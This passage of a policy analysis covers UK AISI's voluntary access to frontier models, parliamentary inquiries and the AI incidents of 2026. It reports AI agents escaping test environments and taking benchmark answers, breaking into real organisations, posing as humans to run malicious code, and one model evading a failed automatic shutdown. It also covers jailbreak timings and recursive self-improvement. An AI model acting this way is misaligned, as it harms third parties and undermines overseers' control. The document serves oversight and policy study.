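Ministers conceded much less on disclosure. According to Burges Salmon, they said AISI was working with several developers but that they could not publish many of the details because these were commercially sensitive. Wiggin, another law firm, reported that work was continuing on access agreements for testing before and after release. So fourteen months after Bletchley, the government was still negotiating the terms of the access that Donelan had presented as secured.

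Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer would not want competitors to learn what an unreleased model can do, and details of how testers defeated its safeguards might help criminals. But neither reason explains why ministers could not name a company that had refused a test, or summarise findings once a model was on sale. AISI had already published results for five public models. In September 2026 its director told another committee in writing which model AISI had been unable to get, so the government could evidently disclose this.

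In the response, ministers also promised to put AISI on a "statutory footing", meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it and define its functions. AISI exists by ministerial decision, so ministers have been able to rename it repeatedly and narrow its remit without a vote. An Act would make AISI harder to abolish but would not necessarily oblige companies to give it anything. Ministers said they aimed to strengthen its role in "leading voluntary collaboration". Only the promised binding rules for developers could have made testing compulsory.

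### What happened to the promised law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers were still repeating the promise a year after taking office, but they talked more and more about AISI's voluntary work.

On 24 February 2025 the government told Parliament in a written statement (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025) that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI can test open models without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test closed ones. The previous government had told peers that it had no testing agreements with Chinese firms.

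In June 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the technology secretary would make testing before release mandatory. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to deliver the manifesto commitment, then turned to AISI's research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In October ministers were asked to assess how mandatory testing would affect the risk to the public. Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, replied that AISI evaluated models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. It had tested more than 30 since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament, but that figure combines models tested before release with models already released.

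By December some of the government's supporters were complaining. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour author blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill and argued that AISI should become the regulator. The author had signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and so wanted a much stricter law than the one in the manifesto. On 8 January 2026 a speaker in Parliament said it was still unclear how the government would eventually regulate AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

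Narayan's answer in the Commons on 20 May 2026 suggests that the frontier law had become a lower priority. Asked how the government was ensuring responsible development, he named AISI, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Such regulation applies to organisations that use a model, such as a bank or hospital, while the manifesto had promised rules for the companies that build one. Two weeks later, a peer urging the government to legislate quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", according to Parallel Parliament.

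In January 2025 ministers promised a consultation "shortly", but 22 months later it had still not led to a law. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps. AI companies were still free to refuse AISI's evaluations on 1 December. By then, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham had asked them to be transparent and was "offering the expertise" of AISI to evaluate their models.

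### Losing access in 2026

In April 2026 voluntary access looked like a success. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test it, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article republished by *The Indian Express*. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

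Anthropic launched a successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September and did not give it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and comparable American bodies had received it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

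The letter assured MPs that Anthropic had not singled out AISI, but it also confirmed that AISI was no longer the exception, as it had been under a similar restriction in April.

De Zoete also argued that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If the leading models have similar abilities, ministers can learn roughly what frontier models can do from tests of Astra. They can learn much less about whether Mythos 5.1's safeguards work, because each developer builds its own.

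On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Two days earlier Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

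US officials wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the model, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software will find them in those systems too. The day before Politico's report, Australia had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. The senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of Astra is consistent with that claim only if the Americans had already finished their own review.

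Even a short American review could harm AISI's testing, because there is little time to test a model before release. In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes a model four weeks before launch and the American review takes three of those weeks. AISI then has one week to test the model and persuade the developer to fix any problems it finds.

It is less certain that the White House caused the Mythos 5.1 decision. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, and quoted the company as saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". But Bloomberg said that Anthropic had not explained why it did not share Mythos 5.1 with AISI. British officials had told the *Financial Times* that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. If they are right, lobbying the White House would not necessarily solve the problem.

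Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said ministers had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers "to retain access", including at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and a *Telegraph* article on 11 October. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks.

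The only model Narayan identified was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is weak evidence that the dispute was over. He may also have had those companies' models in mind, but The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not specify all the models AISI was evaluating, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan did not promise that the arrangement would last, saying that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ...".

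| Model | Developer | What the public record shows about AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | Early access, according to Politico in April 2024 |
| Mythos | Anthropic | Tested in April 2026; AISI was the only non-US government body with access |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before release, according to AISI's director |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No access at its launch on 1 September 2026 |
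| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Launched on 22 September, amid the reported US request; the minister did not name it on 12 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Launched on 22 September, amid the reported US request; the minister did not name them on 12 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Tests under way on 12 October 2026 |

### The case for voluntary access

In 2023 Donelan argued for testing first and legislating later because it was faster. AISI's work on Mythos supports her argument, since a regulator that had to issue a formal demand and wait for an appeal would struggle to publish findings within a week. But the argument is weaker now, because ministers have had more than enough time to legislate in the three years since Bletchley.

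Technical cooperation is a stronger reason. To test a model properly, AISI may need the developer's engineers to explain odd results. A court can order a company to hand over a model, but it would find it much harder to make its staff cooperate. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of simulated attackers, told the *New York Times* that developers try to fix the problems his team reports and then reply. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

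Safeguards appear to have improved. AISI reported in December 2025 that the time its researchers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, had risen from minutes to several hours. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also reported that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. AISI's advice may have contributed to the improvement, but developers have their own safety teams, and the figures do not separate their effects.

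Companies also benefit from cooperating with AISI, even if they dislike regulation. DSIT argued when it founded AISI that only governments have the sensitive knowledge needed for tests involving national security. Cooperation depends on AISI keeping companies' secrets, and developers might show it less if they expected it to punish them for what it found, which is a reason to keep enforcement separate from testing. The Commons business committee wanted a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

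### The case for a legal power

Voluntary testing is most likely to miss the models that most need it, because a company has the strongest reason to refuse when it suspects its model will do badly or is racing a competitor to launch. If only confident companies take part, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is. Nobody can measure this effect while ministers decline to say who has refused.

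The Commons business committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI concludes that a model gives novices serious help with a cyber attack and the developer disagrees, AISI can try to persuade the company or publish its findings, but it cannot delay the launch. A law that only gave AISI access would leave the launch decision with the developer. The Lords committee had also asked for a power to suspend releases.

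Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, suggested that AISI should depend less on early access. It could support the growth of British firms that check AI systems, and set the standards that the government requires when it hires them. This would make AISI more useful to other countries and perhaps harder to exclude. AISI already offers Inspect, a free tool for running evaluations that several other national institutes use, but Inspect can only evaluate models that its user can access.

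The September dispute is the hardest case for supporters of a legal power, because the obstacle may have been the US government. If British law required an American company to hand over a model and the White House asked it to wait, the company would probably follow the White House. Britain's main leverage would be to bar untested models from its market. But Anthropic could have obeyed such a law and still withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, because it was offering the model only to American organisations.

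## What did MPs hear and recommend after the AI incidents of 2026?

By September 2026, when ministers were negotiating over access to new models, committees had evidence of a kind that did not exist in 2023 or 2024. During tests that summer, AI agents (models that can use software tools) had broken into the systems of real organisations. These cases showed that models might cause harm without being asked, whereas earlier witnesses had mainly discussed how a model could help someone who wanted to cause it.

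### Incidents inside the tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment during an internal cyber evaluation and taken the answers to a benchmark from Hugging Face. The Indian Express reported that two agents were involved and that OpenAI had given the models broader capabilities than usual to measure their cyber skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

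AISI disclosed its own incident in early August. It said that during routine cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The Indian Express reported that in the worst case an agent invented online identities to pose as a human and sought approval to run malicious code on a live website. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the newspaper that the actions had failed and that AISI had stopped them quickly. AISI described the actions as "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations".

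AISI's figure of ten runs in 122, about one in twelve, does not measure how often these models misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI was testing versions that the public could not get, on cyber tasks, with internet access. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into a real organisation, or about one per 47,000 runs. The two rates are not comparable, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts.

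In 2023, Stuart Russell suggested to the Lords committee that breaking into another computer should be a "red line", and that a model which crossed it in testing should be disqualified. That rule would have disqualified GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, for its attack on Hugging Face. Britain had no such rule, so MPs could only ask questions.

### What the AI minister told Parliament

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. Her letter, which the House of Commons published, asked him four things about the Hugging Face incident:

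- what it implied for the UK's AI safety framework;
- what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether he thought them adequate;
- what the government had discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing controls, and how confident it was in their testing before release;
- whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who had explained the Bletchley testing agreement to her committee's predecessor in 2023. Anthropic, one of the companies in that agreement, had since appointed him to a global lobbying role. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a "clear conflict of interest" and wanted a reply by 18 September.

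Three days after her letter, Narayan made a written statement to the whole House, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). It described the incidents in general terms and reported one measurement. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above that trend. Doubling every five months is slightly more than a fivefold increase each year.

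The minister argued that the incidents needed context. They had all happened in testing or development, sometimes after testers had deliberately reduced safeguards. Some environments were misconfigured, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation, and kept acting as if they were after they reached the real internet. Narayan said that existing security practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

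That may be true, but it is a judgement about what would have happened, and the statement included no test of it. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had failed to apply this practice despite knowing more about the risks than almost anyone. If they did not follow good advice voluntarily, publishing more advice may not be enough.

The statement answered only part of Onwurah's letter. It assessed the incidents and listed money for defence, including £115 million for two programmes, on AI biosecurity and on the government's ability to respond to incidents involving agents. It did not say whether anyone had to report such incidents or whether voluntary commitments were adequate. The government would consider whether to strengthen protections through its cyber security framework, a forthcoming statutory code or technical guidance. AISI had stopped the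 relevant tests, investigated and published the results, and was tightening its own controls.

The Commons business committee also wrote to the minister, on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The human rights committee's AI bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to six MPs and six peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, but one part deals with regulators testing systems before they go on the market.

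The committee objected that British law mostly puts responsibility on an AI system's users rather than its designers. Regulators could neither test a system before its release nor block one that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee wanted an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and a single regulator to enforce it. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that the committee also wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques.

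The report used the July attack as an example of AI ignoring or overriding its instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The committee held its final evidence session on 25 February, five months before the attack, so none of its witnesses answered questions about it in public. The committee already had other evidence for the conclusion that the attack illustrated, including testimony about models whose behaviour nobody could fully understand or predict.

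Some of the evidence the committee heard weakens the case for new powers. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that several regulators had told the committee their biggest obstacle was a lack of resources, not a lack of legal powers. They may be right about the harms they already regulate, such as a biased recruitment tool. More money seems less likely to let them inspect an unreleased frontier model, because no regulator has that job.

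In its November reply, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for AISI, and said it would keep the existing framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Ministers had told the Commons science committee in January 2025 that they would put AISI on a statutory footing, so the government was going back on a promise as well as rejecting a recommendation.

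### Preparing for 13 October

On 22 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing. The questions in the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included whether companies should decide for themselves if a model was powerful enough to need independent testing, and whether they accepted compulsory reporting of serious incidents, such as deceptive behaviour and signs that human control was failing.

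Byrne had already concluded that Britain's policy framework was "not yet fit for the future", writing in his letters that recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers showed this (quoted in LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*). Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that he later told *Wired* the session was meant to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A chair may reasonably hold a hearing to make a point, but the choice and order of witnesses then deserve more attention than usual.

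The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels at hourly intervals. Former employees went first, so MPs could then put those witnesses' criticisms to the companies. The day before, Rough had told MPs in a Commons Library briefing that experts still disagreed about what risks AI posed, how likely they were and how best to reduce them.

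| Panel | Witnesses and their posts | Main evidence on testing and control |
|---|---|---|
| 2pm | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project; Aengus Lynch, AI researcher; Steven Adler, Guidelight AI Standards; Geoffrey Irving, Resolution | Companies take "catastrophically high" risks; staff face pressure not to raise concerns |
| 3pm | Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic; Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI; Owen Larter, Google DeepMind; Rob Sherman, Meta | Companies say they would not release unsafe models, but disagree about binding rules |
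| 4pm | Henry de Zoete, AISI; Cat Little, Cabinet Office; Alexandra Jones, Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AISI does not certify models and cannot stop a release; the system is voluntary |

### The former employees

A former OpenAI researcher told MPs that AI firms were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). The researcher also said that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. The 5% figure is a second-hand opinion from someone who had worked for a competitor, and it has the same weakness as the forecasts that Russell passed on from his colleagues in 2023. MPs could not ask the Anthropic employee what the 5% covered or how anyone might check it.

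The panel was better evidence about how companies treat their own staff, which former employees could describe at first hand. According to the Society for Computers & Law, they described commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage people from raising concerns. This affects how far Parliament can rely on companies' internal tests. If testers risk losing money by talking about problems they find, outsiders will hear about fewer problems than exist.

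### The four companies

By the time of the hearing, all four companies had confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's summary of September's news. Their representatives gave MPs different answers about regulation. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said rules should be mandatory. Duff Gordon of OpenAI said some should be, beginning with incident reporting, and that voluntary commitments were a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a binding framework when a member asked him directly, and said the company's priority was standards. Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing sector regulators (Infobae).

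In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's recent decision to scrap the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model as evidence that the company was "not racing to the bottom". He said OpenAI had scrapped the model's release because "it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment", meaning that its behaviour was not close enough to what its developer intended.

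This is the clearest case MPs heard of a test result stopping a release, and it shows that a company will sometimes accept a large commercial cost without a law requiring it. But OpenAI designed the tests, chose the standard and judged the result, and MPs do not know what a model must do to "refuse enough". They also cannot see any cases in which a developer released a model despite a poor result, so one cancelled release reveals little about how often internal tests change a decision.

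Booth-Smith said Anthropic believed its deployed models were safe and had mitigations in place. He said the most immediate risk was in cyber security, where Mythos was finding "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month", and that it was possible models could help people create biological or chemical weapons. The Mythos figure comes from use of the model, not a controlled comparison, and he did not say how many of the flaws were serious or would have been found by specialists without Mythos. Defenders can also use the discoveries to repair their systems.

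A member also asked what the companies would do if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate immediately and, if it controlled the model, could halt its training or deployment. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. Both added that their companies do not always control models that other companies host, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

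Under Booth-Smith's promise, the developer would decide whether AISI's evidence was convincing. Disagreement is most likely when the evidence comes from a test with a small sample or a debatable method, as much of the evidence in this field does. Companies may also struggle to stop a model that they do control. Fladgate described an incident on 20 September, without naming the developer, in which an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

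### AISI and the officials

De Zoete told MPs that AISI did not certify, approve or reject models. AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model that the institute considered dangerous. Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for the time being (Infobae).

The lack of a decision-maker mattered less in 2023, when AISI's evaluations were new and nobody had results to act on. By October 2026, AISI had measured rapid progress on cyber tasks and watched agents act against real people, so it had become a practical problem that nobody in the room had the job of stopping the release of a model AISI judged too dangerous.

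During the session, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, was nearby giving his annual speech on threats. He said the misuse of AI he gave most weight to was in biological weapons, although it had not yet happened. Byrne linked the two events, and the committee later cited the speech in its report. McCallum's warning was an intelligence judgement, and the public could not examine its basis.

The next day Byrne said that MPs had heard of "catastrophic risks", "disarray among the tech giants" over rules, and an admission that the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee). His committee would keep its inquiry open and meanwhile publish reports on particular issues. It would also compare the evidence it heard with the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health.

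### *Guardrails for growth*

The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it on 18 November. By comparison, the Lords committee had taken almost seven months over its inquiry. Ministers therefore received recommendations while the incidents were still recent, but the committee had less time to check what witnesses had said.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and its footnote cites questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23. The former employees spoke first, and the committee's footnotes refer to questions as high as 199, so the cited answers almost certainly came from them. AISI's measurement of cyber tasks, public since May, would have been firmer support for the claim about speed.

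The report presents safety as an economic policy. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The committee converted this into up to £38 billion of extra output annually, and the same method gives about £12 billion at the lower end of the range. The committee argued that people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that the incidents had damaged that trust. The OECD estimates don't show that rules would increase adoption, which is the step in the argument that most needs evidence.

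The table lists the report's ten gaps, with the remedies as the Society for Computers & Law summarised them. The last column adds events from 2026 relevant to each gap.

| Gap | What the committee wanted | Related evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Ministers to set limits, using AISI's evidence | AISI says neither yes nor no to a model |
| Legal powers for access to models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI |
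| Independent verification of safety claims | A regulator able to require it | Companies apply different safety thresholds and judge themselves |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | A power to pause high-risk training and testing | Agents escaped tests at OpenAI |
| Safety evidence before release | Compulsory assessments with independent scrutiny | OpenAI used its own tests to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra |
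| Incident reporting | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses | Existing reporting arrangements are fragmented |
| Power to stop | A regulator able to delay, prohibit or suspend | AISI cannot block a release |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards | Nobody can reliably recall a widely copied model |
| Liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain | Agents broke into other organisations' systems |
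| Whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns | Former staff described contractual and financial pressure |

The summer's incidents relate much more closely to some of these gaps than to others. They happened during testing and development, so a law that only required a safety assessment before release would not have prevented them. Early access for AISI would not have prevented them either, as AISI had an incident of its own while testing models it had access to. The most relevant remedies are controls on testing and a duty to report near misses, and the committee insisted that safeguards apply while developers are still building a system.

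Compulsory reporting would need a careful definition of "incident". According to Fladgate, Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had exceeded the limits that independent evaluators considered acceptable. A regulator that received all of these might overlook the important ones. But if companies decided which were serious enough to report, they would again be assessing themselves.

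### Who would set the limits?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed that AISI supply technical evidence, ministers decide which risks society should accept, and a new regulator enforce those decisions. It gave ministers that role because they are accountable to Parliament. It also thought that companies, the public and MPs should know who sets a limit, what evidence supports it, how to challenge it and who acts when somebody exceeds it.

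A test cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. If ministers decided that an agent must take unsanctioned action in fewer than 1% of test runs, AISI would need about 300 clean runs to show that a model had passed, by the same statistics as for a chatbot's refusals. That is far more than the 122 runs it reported on in August. By setting a limit, ministers would therefore also decide how much testing a developer must undergo and how long it will take.

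Political control is also risky, because a minister who is trying to attract investment from an AI company may be reluctant to set a limit that its next model would fail. The human rights committee's plan reduces that risk, since its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted the regulator to set policy as well as enforce it. But voters would find it harder to remove the person who chose the limit. The business committee's plan is easier to defend on democratic grounds, provided ministers have to publish their limits and reasons.

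The business committee wanted a separate regulator mainly because it thought AISI's expertise needed enforceable law to back it up. Separation would also protect developers' willingness to cooperate with AISI and avoid a conflict of interest. AISI had run tests that went wrong, and a regulator inside AISI would have been investigating its own colleagues.

Keeping the regulator separate from AISI would not completely protect AISI's relations with developers. The regulator would need technical evidence, and if most of it came from AISI, developers would know that anything they showed AISI might lead to a ban. The regulator could employ its own testers instead, but it would then be recruiting the same people as AISI, whose work the committee had said depends on access to scarce talent.

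### Objections, and the government's silence

The Lords committee's worry about regulatory capture also applies to the two companies that asked MPs for binding rules. In September, OpenAI had published proposals for independent assessments, rules on when development should slow or stop, and duties aimed at the largest companies. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* described "an obvious self-interested element" in these proposals. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission made a similar complaint that month about AI companies' requests for exemptions from competition law.

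The business committee's proposals partly answer this objection, because the duties would fall on developers of designated high-risk systems. Most of the duties would probably not apply to a small company that adapts an existing model for accountants, but they would apply to one that wanted to compete with OpenAI at the frontier. The effect on competition would then depend on how much an assessment cost.

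Larter and Sherman represented a different objection, that technical standards and existing regulators can provide much of the oversight needed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued in September that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports his argument, but all four companies had those incentives throughout the summer and still had containment failures.

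British law also has limited reach over American and Chinese developers. The committee noted that Chinese firms increasingly release open-weight models, which are cheap to adopt. A British regulator could suspend a service in the UK but not pause a training run in California. The committee therefore called for an international convention alongside its proposed AI Safety and Security Bill, which it wanted in the next session of Parliament. It asked ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and said that international negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

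The government had not published a response to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. Under the usual two-month target, its reply is due by 18 January 2027. Judging by their reply to the human rights committee, ministers may keep the question of a bill under review, but they sent that reply before the Prime Minister read MPs parts of AISI's letter on 30 November.

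## What did the Prime Minister tell MPs from AISI's letter?

Andy Burnham made his first appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026, about four months after he became Prime Minister. The committee questions Prime Ministers for 90 minutes several times a year, according to the New Statesman's *Four things we learned from Starmer’s liaison committee grilling* (2026). Burnham had two reasons to talk about AI. The previous week, a cyber attack had forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions. On Sunday 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him a four-page letter about AI risk. He read parts of the letter to MPs.

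Members probably had no chance to study the letter beforehand, unless Burnham's office had sent it to them privately. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) first appeared at 2.58pm, before the letter went up on the government website at 3.24pm. The broadcaster LBC's report quotes Burnham's answers at length but none of the members' questions. That evening his office also published his *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

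### What AISI claimed

The central idea in the Prime Minister's account of AISI's letter was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without people, and the new AI then does the same. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes passages he read out, and the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quotes others. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* repeats Politico's summary.

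| AISI's claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI companies use AI to build their next models | Observation |
| This is accelerating | Measurement, with wide error margins |
| How far it will go is "highly uncertain" | Judgement |
| Self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" | Judgement about a trend |
| Signs of it may appear only once it has begun | Judgement |
| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations" | Tests of existing models |
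| No reliable evidence shows that they will be adequate for much more capable systems | A reading of the research |
| AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them | Judgement, based on the rest |

The claim about current safety techniques has the firmest support, since AISI's own researchers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. The next claim is about much more capable systems, which cannot be tested because they do not exist. AISI was saying that nobody had shown the techniques would work on those systems, not predicting that they would fail, and one convincing study would disprove this claim.

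AISI introduced its conclusion with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". The passages that Burnham read out give no probability of losing control and no date.

### How fast cyber tasks are getting longer

ITPro reported that Burnham's comments drew on AISI's research into cyber tasks. AISI had found that the length of tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models in the data, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

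The "length" of a task is the time a human specialist would need to do it, which may be very different from the time the model takes. Researchers test a model on tasks of various known lengths and estimate the length at which its success rate falls below a chosen standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds at 85% of one-hour tasks, 60% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its task length is a little over an hour if the standard is 80%, but nearly six hours if the standard is 50%, so a task-length figure means little unless the success rate is also given.

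The doubling time is easier to compare, but small changes in it have large effects. If it is eight months, the tasks models can complete become about 2.8 times longer in a year. If it is four months, they become eight times longer. Ministers have cited different figures. In April 2026 two ministers warned British businesses that new models could do work that had "previously required rare expertise" (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). According to Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, they cited AISI testing that put the doubling time at four months. In September the AI minister told Parliament that it had been five months since late 2024. The figures may cover different models or periods, and one strong new model can sharply change a trend based on a small number of leading models.

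Like other cyber tests, this measurement is limited because testers know that every task has a solution and the result does not show how much a model would help novices. It also cannot settle the letter's main question. Progress at breaking into computers makes progress at designing better AI more likely, since both involve writing software, but a model could become excellent at hacking without having any good ideas about how to train its successor.

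Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That count depends on how many victims come forward and how they decide that an attacker used AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* noted that he gave no breakdown between public and private organisations. Burnham also said the "speed and nature" of the activity at the DWP indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, an inference from an investigation only days old. If the NCSC's count is sound, a lot has changed since 2023, when Chris Anley told peers that his security firm saw almost no direct evidence of AI in the incidents it handled.

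### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most detailed published evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which appeared on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

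The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The result depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

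METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but said this estimate was very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

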